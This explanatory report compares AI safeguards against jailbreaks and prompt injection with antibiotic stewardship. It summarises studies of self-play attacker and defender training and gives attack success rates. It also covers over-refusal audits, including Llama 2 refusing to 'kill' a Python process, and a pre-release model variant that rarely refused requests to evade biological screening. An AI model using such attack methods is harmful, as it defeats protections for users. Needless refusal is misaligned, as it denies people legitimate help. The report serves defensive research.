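In the simple model of human attackers, withholding a safeguard preserves it only if each failed attempt makes the next more likely to succeed. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested at OpenAI whether this happens with an AI attacker. They gave it the same number of attempts either independently or in sequence, when it could see the results of earlier attempts. It succeeded more often in sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. AI attackers evidently learn from failure, so exposing a fixed defence to them makes it easier to defeat.

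How much a refusal helps attackers depends on how much it reveals, so a developer can keep refusing and still teach attackers less. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that check each action an AI agent proposes, in a setting where the attacker can read the message that follows a rejection. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time against a guardrail that gave no explanation and 39.3% against one that explained its rejections using hand-written rules. When a guardrail revised its explanations over repeated contests with an attacker, the rate fell to 31.1%, and agents under attack completed 9.8 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks.

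Even a strong defence fails more often under repeated attack. In *CoER* (2026), a study of prompt injection, the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded rose from 0.25% after one attempt to 4.97% after eight. Eight independent attempts with a 0.25% chance each would have reached about 2%. The excess is not necessarily due to learning, because the attempts came from four different attackers and some may have been better than others.

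### Training attacker and defender together

GPT-Red is an AI attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and used to strengthen its own models. The method is self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve by competing:

1. A defender begins an ordinary task, such as searching the web for a user.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. It may alter one thing that the defender will read, and can try out drafts before submitting a final version.
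3. The attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both sides, and the cycle starts again.

Because the defender must also complete its task, it can't win by refusing everything.

In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate against one defender rose and fell repeatedly. The attacker found a strategy that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Simple attacks appeared early, and some of the stronger, more complex ones appeared only late in training.

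The defender's robustness on separate tests rose almost steadily throughout this sequence, even as easy attacks died out and harder ones replaced them. That replacement looks, on its own, like the evolution of resistance, but the defender resisted more attacks overall, so the result is closer to enrichment than to a true increase. Defenders trained against a fixed attacker improved more slowly and ended up less robust, whether or not that attacker could try out drafts.

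The attacks also showed no sign of a fitness cost. Later versions of the attacker beat almost every version of the defender more often than earlier ones did. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on other OpenAI models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Relaxing a defence would therefore not put such attacks at a disadvantage that could make them rarer.

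### Why the number of defenders matters

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow class of attack. The replicator equation may explain why. If attack A succeeds 60% of the time against a certain defender and attack B 10%, then under this equation A grows from half of attempts to more than 99% after 10 units of training time. If the attacker also meets a second defender equally often, and A succeeds 10% of the time against that one and B 60%, both attacks succeed 35% of the time on average and neither displaces the other. An attacker that first probes the defender and then picks the right attack succeeds 60% of the time, so training favours probing.

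In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one defender often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker was targeting each defender's particular weakness. Similarly, varied treatment can preserve several strains of bacteria.

Varied attacks are dangerous when used against a model, but they are also useful for training it. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained two copies of the same defender in the same way, one on attacks from a single method (PAIR) and the other on attacks that an AI attacker had discovered without any examples to copy. The first defender mostly learned to resist PAIR. It reduced the harm from PAIR by 72 to 87%, but its results against three other methods ranged from a 26% reduction to a 1% increase. The second did much less well against PAIR but reduced the harm from the other three by 46 to 75%.

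### How GPT-5.6 handled unfamiliar attacks

To train GPT-Red itself, OpenAI used many of its earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, as defenders. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, but held back the strongest half of them, and whole categories of task, for testing.

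| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Stronger GPT-Red attacks than those in training, and unfamiliar kinds of task | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in scenarios from a 2025 public contest | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the same contest | None succeeded |
| One hard category of direct prompt injection | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

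GPT-5.6 had clearly learned more than a list of old attacks, but GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and many of the test attacks, so some of the tests favour GPT-5.6. The contest attacks are more independent, but contestants wrote them for older models and could not revise them after seeing GPT-5.6's responses. GPT-5.1 also had substantial robustness training, and GPT-5.6 differs from it in many ways besides training on GPT-Red's attacks.

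The larger limitation for refusal training is that these results mainly concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images. A model can resist instructions hidden in a web page and still answer a disguised harmful question from its own user. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated jailbreak attacker and allowed it up to 60 queries per harmful request. It succeeded on 93.7% of requests to GPT-5.5, which had been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, and on 78.2% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

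### One generation against another

If both sides improve, the current attacker's success rate against the current defender may not change. Biologists call this a Red Queen race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in the same place. To detect progress, researchers have to test each side against older opponents.

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) set attackers against defenders on coding tasks. The attacker completed a programming task while hiding a known type of security weakness, and was rewarded only if an actual exploit worked. The defender reviewed the code. Each side was a population of four models, and every 50 rounds the researchers replaced the weakest with a mutated or recombined version of the stronger ones. The attacker's evasion rate against the original defender rose from 19% to 37%, and the defender's accuracy against the original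 attacker rose from 62% to 89%, where guessing would score 50%. Yet evasion of the current defender averaged 14%, with no significant trend.

The same method worked against jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time against a model without a guardrail, 9.2% with a guardrail trained by ordinary supervised learning, and 4.6% with the guardrail trained against a changing attacker.

Such an arms race can make attacks more effective against defences outside it. As Pahwa and colleagues trained their jailbreak attacker, its success rate against WildGuard, a publicly released guardrail that stayed the same throughout, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The same prompts succeeded only 9.3% of the time against the guardrail trained alongside the attacker. This resembles cross-resistance in bacteria, as when adapting to chloramphenicol also protected *E. coli* against doxycycline.

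Qi and colleagues tested attackers and guardrails from different stages against one another. Their attacker collects, mutates and combines strategies, and its library grew from 50 to 200. The attacker from the 150-strategy stage succeeded 84% of the time against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage. Later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better. The success rate of attack families kept out of training fell from 54% at the first stage to 26% at the last.

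The gains from extra rounds tend to shrink. Markasserithodi and colleagues ran three cycles, and the average harm score across five unfamiliar attack methods fell from 0.479 to 0.272, then 0.162, then 0.115. The score for requests in less common languages, where they had found a small increase, fell from 0.115 to 0.104 with further training. *EvoDefense* (2026) compared 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds and found that most of the improvement came by the second. For one model, the success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 8.1% to 2.8% between the first and second rounds, but another attack's success rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6% by the fifth.

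In Markasserithodi and colleagues' experiment, the share of attacks that avoided a refusal rose from 51% to 76% over the three cycles, while the average harm score of the answers fell from 0.47 to 0.22. This looks a little like a fitness cost. However, the later defenders may have given vaguer answers to any attack, which would lower the harm score even if the attacks had not become worse.

### New attacks from old parts

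Training on past attacks can protect against future ones only if the two have something in common. Markasserithodi and colleagues started their attacker without any known jailbreaks and rewarded it for getting harmful answers that matched the original request. The attacker arrived at fictional settings and role play, which people had been using for years. Their explanation is that many attack methods share a few basic elements, so a defender that learns to recognise those elements can resist methods it has never seen. The comparison between the two training sets supports this, although PAIR and translation are partial exceptions.

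Qi and colleagues' attacker recombines strategies by applying up to three in a row. With 200 strategies, there are about eight million possible sequences (200³). A defence could not learn every sequence separately, but one that recognised the 200 components could in principle handle most of them. The attacker's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2% to 56.5% without recombination, and to 52.0% without new strategies collected from public sources.

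This is more like bacteria exchanging genes than like mutation. It makes selection for entirely new kinds of attack less likely, but it also means a developer can't treat an old attack as permanently solved, since it may return as part of a new one.

### The price in needless refusals

A defender can improve its score against attacks by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. After one cycle, Markasserithodi and colleagues' defender answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. It answered 96% of harmless questions about the privacy of public figures but 8% of harmless questions set in games or fiction.

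Qi and colleagues avoided much of this by training the guardrail to allow harmless prompts disguised in the same ways as harmful ones. They then repeated the training without some of these examples and tested each version on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Harmless examples in training | Harmless lookalikes allowed |
|---|---|
| Plain and disguised | 80.0% |
| Plain only | 59.0% |
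| None | 25.0% |

The versions with fewer harmless examples also caught more harmful prompts, so a developer who looked only at attacks would have preferred them. But Pahwa and colleagues' guardrail cut jailbreak success by almost 90% while raising refusals of safe XSTest prompts only from 2.1% to 3.8%, so a stronger defence need not cause much over-refusal.

### Models newer than GPT-5.6

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that in its own tests GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which reach the model through outside material such as web pages (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether robustness rose or fell between the two models. The remaining 2.87% matters for an agent that reads a lot of hostile material. If each indirect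 injection independently had that chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 24 succeeded would be about 50%.

Robustness can also disappear for reasons unrelated to attackers. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran in late October 2026, using requests for help in evading biological screening. An early variant with the separate biological classifiers switched off rarely refused, unlike earlier models in the same condition. SecureBio told OpenAI, and within about a week of the preliminary findings SecureBio had an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The public had not yet used the model, so its refusals could not have worn out through use. A change in training probably caused the low refusal rate, and another change fixed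 it far faster than anyone could replace a failing antibiotic.

### When repeated attacks strengthen a defence

Exposure to attacks helps a defence mainly when the two keep changing together. In the two studies that compared training methods most directly, training against an attacker that adapts worked better.

| Outcome | Training on fixed attacks or a fixed attacker | Training against an adapting attacker |
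|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reviewing unfamiliar applications (Pahwa and colleagues) | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| Harmful prompts caught across nine tests (Qi and colleagues) | 89.6% | 95.0% |
| Success of unfamiliar attack families, where lower is better (Qi and colleagues) | 49% | 26% |

In the second row, the fixed attacks came from the strongest version of the attacker, and both guardrails trained on the same number of examples. The advantage therefore came from facing attacks aimed at the guardrail's current weaknesses, not just from facing stronger or more attacks. The attacker's ability still matters. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that a defender became more robust when it trained against a 14-billion-parameter model than against a 7-billion-parameter one.

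The defence must also keep practising against old attacks, because patching the newest can reopen earlier weaknesses. Man and colleagues save every version of the attacker and guardrail and record how often each attacker *i* beats each guardrail *j* in a table *M*. They then choose the mixture *x* of attackers that does best against the strongest mixture *y* of guardrails:

$$x^\star \in \arg\max_x \min_y \; x^{\mathsf T} M y$$

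Suppose an old attacker beats the old guardrail 10% of the time and the new one 50%, while a new attacker beats the old guardrail 60% of the time and the new one 5%. The formula gives the old attacker 58% of the next round's practice. Training only against the new attacker would make the new guardrail look excellent despite its weakness against the old one. Using this method and rules written in plain language, Man and colleagues reduced attack success from 78.4% to 14.1% in their main test, and agents still completed more than 85% of legitimate tasks when not under attack.

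A defence trained in this way may still fail against an attacker from outside the contest. Qi and colleagues tried their attacker on models from two earlier projects that had also trained against evolving attackers, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time. *CoER*, by contrast, froze the defender and kept training the attacker, whose success rate never exceeded 0.59%. But that attacker had developed alongside the defender, whereas Qi and colleagues' attacker was new to the models it faced. The studies also tested different threats, jailbreaks in one and prompt injections in the other.

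Repeated exposure to attackers thus weakens a fixed defence, because attackers learn from it and from one another, but strengthens one that is trained on varied, current attacks. An antibiotic can't learn from the bacteria that survive it, so doctors have to preserve its effectiveness by using it less. An AI developer who kept a defence away from attackers during training would lose the main way to improve it. These experiments support retraining often after release and revealing less in each refusal, rather than refusing fewer harmful requests. The small reversal in *EvoDefense* is the closest they come to showing that too much training against attacks can weaken a defence.

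## Field studies of whether stewardship reduces overuse and resistance

AI developers have reason to copy antimicrobial stewardship only if it works for antibiotics. Field studies provide strong evidence that stewardship programmes improve prescribing, and fairly strong evidence that they don't harm patients. Whether resistance then falls depends on the drug and the bacterium. Resistance fell by half in Finland after doctors cut their use of one class of drugs, but it did not fall in Britain after doctors almost stopped using another class.

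### How auditors judge overuse

Estimates of antibiotic overuse vary widely. The CDC estimates overuse at about 30% of antibiotics in US acute care hospitals. Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, which summarises a 2017 review by Davey and colleagues, puts improper prescribing in hospitals at about half of cases. For US outpatients, *Antibiotic stewardship* (Amábile-Cuevas, 2025) estimates overuse at up to 76%, or 191 million prescriptions in 2023. This estimate applies a rate from a 2018 study to the whole country, so it is best read as an upper limit.

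Part of the variation comes from what auditors count. They usually check each prescription against a guideline to see whether the patient needed an antibiotic and whether the drug, dose and duration were right. Suppose that out of 100 prescriptions, 20 went to patients with no bacterial infection, 15 were for a drug with too broad a spectrum, and 15 ran for too many days. One auditor could correctly report that 20% were unnecessary, and another that 50% were inappropriate. Only the 20 patients without an infection could safely have gone without an antibiotic.

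Hindsight can also lead an audit to count a reasonable prescription as unnecessary. A doctor may treat a feverish patient at night before any laboratory results are available, and an auditor a month later can see that the cultures grew nothing. A fair audit has to judge the decision by what the doctor knew at the time.

### What hospital programmes achieve

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined 221 studies of stewardship programmes, 58 of them randomised trials. Some programmes restricted what doctors could prescribe, while others gave them advice or feedback. In 29 trials, programmes raised the share of patients treated according to hospital policy from 43% to 58%. In 14 trials, they shortened treatment from an average of 11 days to about nine. Cochrane judged the evidence firm enough that more trials comparing stewardship with no stewardship were unlikely to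 change the findings.

Feedback made programmes more effective, but only 4 of 23 randomised trials of advice-based programmes included it. *Understanding antibiotic prescribing in the inpatient setting*, a newer synthesis of 59 studies, also found feedback to be the most effective technique. It reported a 21% relative improvement in rational prescribing.

Stewardship does not seem to harm patients. In 28 trials with 15,827 patients, the death rate was 11% both with and without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from one percentage point fewer deaths with stewardship to no difference, though because of rounding the upper limit could be an increase of less than half a point. Patients under stewardship also went home about a day earlier. However, one trial and six other studies raised concerns that strict rules delayed treatment and damaged trust between infection specialists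 and other doctors.

The evidence on resistance is much weaker. Baur, Gladstone and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation*, pooled 32 studies covering about nine million patient-days. For each, they calculated how many patients per 1,000 patient-days were infected with or carrying resistant bacteria after the programme began, and divided this by the figure from before. They also looked at *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics have killed its competitors. Their results look better than Cochrane's. (Gram-negative and Gram-positive bacteria are two broad groups with different cell walls.)

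| Outcome | Cochrane: median change, with the range of the middle half of studies | Baur and colleagues: pooled change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| *C. difficile* infections | −49% (−81 to −19%) | −32% (−47 to −12%) |
| Resistant Gram-negative bacteria | −13% (−35 to +25%) | −51% (−65 to −32%), multidrug-resistant only |
| Resistant Gram-positive bacteria | −19% (−50 to +23%) | −37% (−55 to −12%), methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) only |

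Cochrane rates its evidence on all three outcomes as very uncertain. The two reviews covered somewhat different bacteria, but study design probably explains much of the difference between their results. According to Baur and colleagues, Davey's figures came from interrupted time series, which measure resistance repeatedly before and after a programme starts and so can account for an existing trend. More than half of the studies in Baur's review only compared the period before a programme with the period after.

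Suppose a hospital has 10, 9 and 8 resistant infections in the three quarters before a programme and 7, 6 and 5 in the three quarters after. A time series shows that infections fell by one a quarter both before and after the programme began. Researchers who compare only the averages, 9 before and 6 after, would credit the programme with a one-third reduction. Such comparisons can also mislead because hospitals tend to start programmes after an outbreak, when resistance is likely to fall anyway.

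When Baur and colleagues split their results by study design, the before-and-after studies showed 34% less resistance. The six interrupted time series showed 20% more, with a confidence interval from 3% less to 50% more. Six studies of different bacteria can't show that stewardship fails, but the overall result clearly depends heavily on the before-and-after studies, which have the weaker design.

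Better hand hygiene may also explain some of the decline in resistance. Resistance fell by 66% when hospitals combined stewardship programmes with better hand hygiene, compared with 17% when they did not. In one French hospital, MRSA fell from 1.09 to 0.17 cases per 1,000 patient-days, but the hospital had introduced isolation and hand hygiene along with its restrictions on antibiotics. Restricting a single drug can also reduce one kind of resistance while increasing another. A German surgical unit that did so reported less MRSA but more *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, a widely used class of antibiotics.

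Later studies are similarly mixed. The most encouraging is *Impact of an Antibiotic Stewardship Program*, an interrupted time series of 6,001 hospital patients from 2011 to 2018. The programme cut antibiotic use by almost a third and halved use of quinolones, a class of broad-spectrum drugs. Resistance to quinolones in *E. coli* had been rising, but began to fall within three months. *Effectiveness of a Multifaced Antibiotic Stewardship Program* reports that in seven Italian intensive care units, the multidrug-resistant share of bacteria in infections acquired there dropped from 57.7% to 48.8%, with no change in mortality. This study was a before-and-after comparison, and the share could have fallen even if the number of resistant infections did not.

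The apparent effect of a South Korean programme on *C. difficile* infections depended heavily on the dates compared. *Sustainability and Impact of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program on Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Consumption* reports 40.5% fewer infections in January 2026 than in January 2025, but the average rate barely changed between the programme's two phases, from 1.10 to 1.03 per 1,000 patient-days. Multidrug-resistant *Acinetobacter*, a cause of hospital pneumonia, fell by 54.4% between the same two Januaries, while MRSA stayed level.

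### Three national cuts in prescribing

Some countries have sharply cut their use of one class of antibiotics, which makes it easier to see whether resistance declines when a drug is used much less.

In Finland in the early 1990s, resistance to the macrolide antibiotic erythromycin was rising in group A streptococci, which cause sore throats and skin infections. National guidelines recommended prescribing fewer macrolides outside hospital. *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics* (Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues, 1997) reports that use fell from 2.40 daily doses per 1,000 people in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992 and stayed near that level. Among more than 39,000 samples collected between 1991 and 1996, the share resistant to erythromycin fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996.

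The simple equation for antibiotic use predicts roughly this result if the Finnish cut took use from above the threshold to below it. Use dropped within a year but resistance declined over several years, which fits a modest fitness cost. At the same rate, resistance would have taken another 12 years to fall to 1%. The study's weakness is that it had no comparison country. Strains of streptococci can spread and decline for reasons unrelated to antibiotic use, so a resistant strain might have faded without any change in prescribing.

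In Britain, by contrast, sulphonamide resistance persisted after prescriptions fell. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (Enne, 2001) reports that prescriptions dropped from 320,000 in 1991 to 7,000 in 1999. At the Royal London Hospital, 39.7% of *E. coli* samples resisted sulphonamides in 1991 and 46.0% in 1999, an increase that could have been due to chance. *Resistance among Escherichia coli to sulphonamides and other antimicrobials* (Bean, Livermore and colleagues, 2005) reports that 45.5% were resistant at the same hospital in 2004.

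The main reason seems to be that genes for resisting sulphonamides sit beside genes for resisting other drugs. Bean, Livermore and Hall (2009), in *Plasmids imparting sulfonamide resistance in Escherichia coli*, examined 38 plasmids carrying *sul2*, the most common sulphonamide resistance gene. 82% of the plasmids also carried resistance to ampicillin, 74% to streptomycin and 45% to trimethoprim. Taking ampicillin therefore favours bacteria that also resist sulphonamides.

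The equation for antibiotic use needs only one more term to show the effect. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the fractions of people taking sulphonamides and ampicillin, *b*₁ and *b*₂ the advantages the plasmid gives in each group, and *c* the fitness cost of carrying it, then:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = u_1b_1 + u_2b_2 - c$$

Suppose sulphonamide use adds 0.02 a year to the log-odds of resistance, ampicillin use adds 0.05, and the fitness cost of resistance subtracts 0.03. The log-odds then rise by 0.04 a year. If doctors stop using sulphonamides altogether, the log-odds still rise by 0.02 a year. Resistance would decline only if doctors also cut ampicillin use by more than two-fifths.

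The fitness cost in this case was probably small as well. Five of the 38 plasmids were closely related to one that earlier work had found to give its host an advantage. Although sulphonamide resistance persisted in *E. coli* at this hospital, resistance to chloramphenicol and kanamycin, two other drugs that doctors now seldom use, fell there between 1999 and 2004.

England provides the best evidence that restricting antibiotics can work. *C. difficile* infections there fell by about 80% after 2006. From 2007, national policy told doctors to avoid or minimise several antibiotic classes, including fluoroquinolones and cephalosporins, and told hospitals to improve cleaning and isolation. Any of these measures could have caused the decline. In *Effects of control interventions on Clostridium difficile infection in England*, Dingle, Didelot and colleagues (2017) separated the measures' effects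 by reading the genomes of more than 4,000 samples.

Better cleaning should reduce the spread of all *C. difficile* strains, whether or not they resist fluoroquinolones. If reduced fluoroquinolone use caused the decline in infections, resistant strains should fall much faster than susceptible ones. In Oxfordshire, infections with resistant strains roughly halved every year, while infections with susceptible strains stayed level. Resistant strains caused about 67% of infections in September 2006 and about 3% in February 2013. The decline appeared in four genetically distinct types, so it was unlikely to be the natural fading of a single strain. Restricting cephalosporins can't explain the pattern either, because nearly all *C. difficile* resists most of them.

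Dingle and colleagues also looked at cases probably caught from an earlier patient. Where the two patients had been in contact in hospital, such cases fell by 79% a year for resistant strains and 13% a year for susceptible strains, though the smaller fall could have been due to chance. Most of the genetic evidence comes from one region, and the policy was not randomised. But comparing resistant with susceptible strains in the same hospitals rules out many of the alternative explanations that weaken the Finnish study.

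A similar comparison could test whether an AI safeguard breeds resistance. If a filter was sustaining the attacks designed to evade it, those attacks should become less common after the developer relaxes the filter, while other attacks should stay about level. A fall in both kinds would suggest another cause, such as attackers losing interest.

The table compares the three countries. Its last column uses the log-odds of resistance. In the European series where resistance was increasing, the log-odds typically rose by 0.056 a year.

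| Country and drug | Change in use | Resistant share | Yearly change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, macrolides | 43% lower within a year | Group A streptococci: 16.5% in 1992, 8.6% in 1996 | −0.19 |
| Britain, sulphonamides | 98% fewer prescriptions over eight years | *E. coli*: 39.7% in 1991, 45.5% in 2004 | +0.02 |
| England, fluoroquinolones | Falling in hospitals from 2005 and outside them from 2007 | *C. difficile* infections in Oxfordshire: about 67% in 2006, 3% in 2013 | −0.65 |

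### Rotating drugs in intensive care

Some hospitals have tried to slow resistance by varying which antibiotics they use instead of using less of them. In cycling, a ward switches its first-choice drug every few weeks, and in mixing, it switches from one patient to the next. Both are based on the idea that bacteria adapt less well when the drug keeps changing, as happened in the laboratory with some pairs of drugs.

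*The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2018) compared the two strategies in eight European intensive care units. Each unit spent nine months on each strategy, in random order, rotating three types of broad-spectrum antibiotic. During cycling, the units changed drug every six weeks. According to Watkins's summary of the result in *Antibiotic cycling is not useful for reducing antibiotic resistant gram negative pathogens* (2018), cycling reduced neither deaths nor the carriage of resistant bacteria compared with mixing.

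*The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on acquisition* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2022) followed individual patients in seven of the units. During cycling, 7.3% of patients acquired resistant bacteria, compared with 5.1% during mixing, a difference that could have been due to chance. Doctors also took fewer samples during mixing, so they may have missed some cases. If either strategy is better, it is probably mixing, which never exposes a whole ward to the same drug for weeks.

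By contrast, Baur and colleagues found that cycling cut resistance by 51%, more than any other type of programme. That figure came from three before-and-after studies. The randomised trial doesn't strictly contradict it, because antibiotic use varied too much between units to compare cycling or mixing with ordinary care. CIDRAP's *Antibiotic cycling, mixing don't affect resistance, study says*, a news story on the trial, reports that it concluded neither strategy is particularly effective. The trial gives stronger evidence that neither clearly beat the other. Still, a hospital would be unwise to expect a 51% reduction from cycling.

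### Whether living conditions matter more than prescribing

Some researchers doubt that prescribing fewer antibiotics can do much to reduce resistance outside hospitals. Collignon and colleagues argued in 2018 that, across countries, resistance follows sanitation and infrastructure more closely than antibiotic use. Amábile-Cuevas makes a similar argument, adding income, corruption and access to healthcare to the list of factors. Amábile-Cuevas cites figures showing that antibiotic use in Europe halved between 2008 and 2018 while resistance rose by 17%, and notes that the United States uses nearly four times as many antibiotics as Mexico, yet bacteria from comparable infections resist treatment more often in Mexico.

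One explanation is that countries record resistant infections, which depend on bacteria reaching patients. Dirty water and crowded hospitals spread resistant bacteria regardless of how they became resistant. Amábile-Cuevas also argues that resistance has become harder to reverse since the first decades of antibiotics. Linked genes have accumulated, resistance usually reduces bacterial fitness only negligibly, and farming uses about 70% of the world's antibiotics. On this view, medical prescribing accounts for only a small part of the pressure on bacteria.

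Comparisons between countries can't rule out that prescribing raises resistance, because rich countries often have both clean water and plenty of antibiotics. Suppose each daily dose per 1,000 people adds one percentage point to resistance, and poor sanitation adds 25. A rich country with good sanitation that uses 20 doses would have 20% resistance, and a poor country with bad sanitation that uses 10 would have 35%. Comparing the two would suggest that antibiotics reduce resistance, even though each country would have less resistance if it used fewer antibiotics. Researchers can adjust for sanitation statistically, but only as well as they can measure it.

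Total antibiotic use can also hide the effect of a particular drug. Dingle and colleagues found that *C. difficile* infections in England followed fluoroquinolone use almost perfectly from 2005 to 2012. But infections fell while total antibiotic use outside hospitals was rising by 4.4% a year, so anyone who looked only at total use would have concluded that prescribing less was irrelevant or even harmful. In Niger, randomised trials showed that azithromycin raised resistance in villages with the same living conditions as the villages on placebo.

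These replies show that antibiotic use affects resistance, but not that a national campaign to reduce use will lower resistance by much. In the example above, halving antibiotic use in the poor country would reduce resistance from 35% to 30%, while fixing the water would reduce it to 10%. For attacks on AI systems, the closest equivalent to sanitation is stopping a working attack from being copied, such as by patching it quickly. This may likewise help more than using safeguards sparingly.

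Amábile-Cuevas would keep stewardship, but proposes that national programmes aim to spare patients side effects and save money, and accepts that hospital programmes may reduce resistance for certain combinations of drug and bacterium. These priorities seem sensible, since the evidence for better prescribing is far stronger than the evidence for less resistance. Programmes should therefore also report each outcome separately. For instance, a World Health Organization guideline describes a programme that cut use of two important types of antibiotic by 60% after an outbreak of resistant *Klebsiella*, but according to Amábile-Cuevas the guideline mentions no change in resistance.

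### Where patients have too few antibiotics

The evidence that stewardship is safe comes mostly from rich countries. Of Cochrane's 221 studies, 183 were from North America or Europe, where a doctor who withholds an antibiotic can usually monitor the patient and change the treatment if needed. *Antibiotic stewardship interventions in hospitals in low-and middle-income countries* (Van Dijck, Vlieghe and Cox, 2018) found only 27 usable studies and rated 24 of them as having a medium or high risk of bias.

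Some of the largest cuts in prescribing were reported without checking what happened to patients. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* describes a Chinese children's hospital that first required approval for certain drugs, which had no significant effect on outpatient prescribing. The hospital then audited its doctors and imposed financial penalties, and outpatient prescriptions fell by 59.4%. The study of this programme did not evaluate the children's health or resistance, and the children may have needed some of the lost prescriptions.

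Withholding antibiotics can lead to deaths where infections are common and doctors are scarce, as the azithromycin trials in Niger showed. Amábile-Cuevas cites evidence that in poorer countries, lack of access to effective antibiotics does more harm than misuse.

These countries also often have the most resistance. In the WHO's surveillance figures for 2023, about one in three infections resisted treatment in the South-East Asian and Eastern Mediterranean regions, compared with one in six worldwide. The gap is uncertain because hospitals with few laboratories tend to test patients whose treatment has already failed, which inflates the resistant share. Even if the figures were exact, a uniform cut in prescribing would be a poor response, because patients in these regions need better access to the drugs that still work. They also need cleaner water, which would reduce their need for antimicrobials.

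### When using less has lowered resistance

Reducing use of an antibiotic has worked best when resistant bacteria then fared worse than susceptible ones, as with cefixime and gonorrhoea in Britain. After England restricted fluoroquinolones, resistant *C. difficile* almost disappeared while susceptible strains in the same hospitals held steady. Slower growth may not explain the decline, because Wasels and colleagues reported in 2015 that the most common resistance mutations did not reduce fitness in laboratory cultures. Restricting a drug may therefore still work when laboratory tests find no loss of fitness.

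Resistance is also less likely to fall if other common drugs keep favouring the same bacteria. Britain's cut in sulphonamide use was the deepest of the three, but ampicillin and other drugs went on selecting for the plasmids that carried sulphonamide resistance. Jailbreaks could persist for a similar reason. If one company relaxed its safeguards, attackers would still have reason to keep a jailbreak that also worked on other companies' models.

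Stewardship has to cut use of the drug that selects for resistance, and the cuts have to last. Finland kept macrolide use down for years while resistance slowly declined, and a study that ended after one year might have found little change. England cut fluoroquinolone use both in hospitals and outside them, so patients were less likely to bring resistant strains into hospital.

If resistance falls far enough, doctors may be able to use the drug again. Fluoroquinolone use in Oxfordshire hospitals began to rise after 2010, but resistant *C. difficile* did not return. Dingle and colleagues think that the resistant form had almost died out, even among people who carried the bacterium without symptoms, and that doctors may have been giving the drug to patients at lower risk of *C. difficile* than before. Doctors cannot expect to return to sulphonamides in this way while almost half of *E. coli*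 still resist them.

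## Records from deployed AI systems: needless refusals and successful attacks

Hospitals begin stewardship by auditing how many prescriptions were unnecessary, and AI developers can audit needless refusals in a similar way. Their newest models seem to make few needless refusals in everyday conversation, though filters for areas such as cybersecurity still block some legitimate work. Records of successful attacks are harder to interpret. Attackers adapt to safeguards, but the best-defended models have become harder to break, and none of the records described here shows that a safeguard led to the attacks that later defeated it.

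### How auditors count needless refusals

Like XSTest, OR-Bench is a collection of questions that only sound dangerous. XSTest pairs its 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that have similar wording, so a model can't do well by reacting to single words. One safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a computer program. Llama 2, a model from 2023, responded that it could not help to kill "any living being, including a Python process".

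OR-Bench is far larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts. A language model produced them by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming. OR-Bench also includes several hundred harmful prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used both collections to audit 21 open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download. They measured over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer, and used another language model to judge the answers. The table gives some of the OR-Bench results.

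| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

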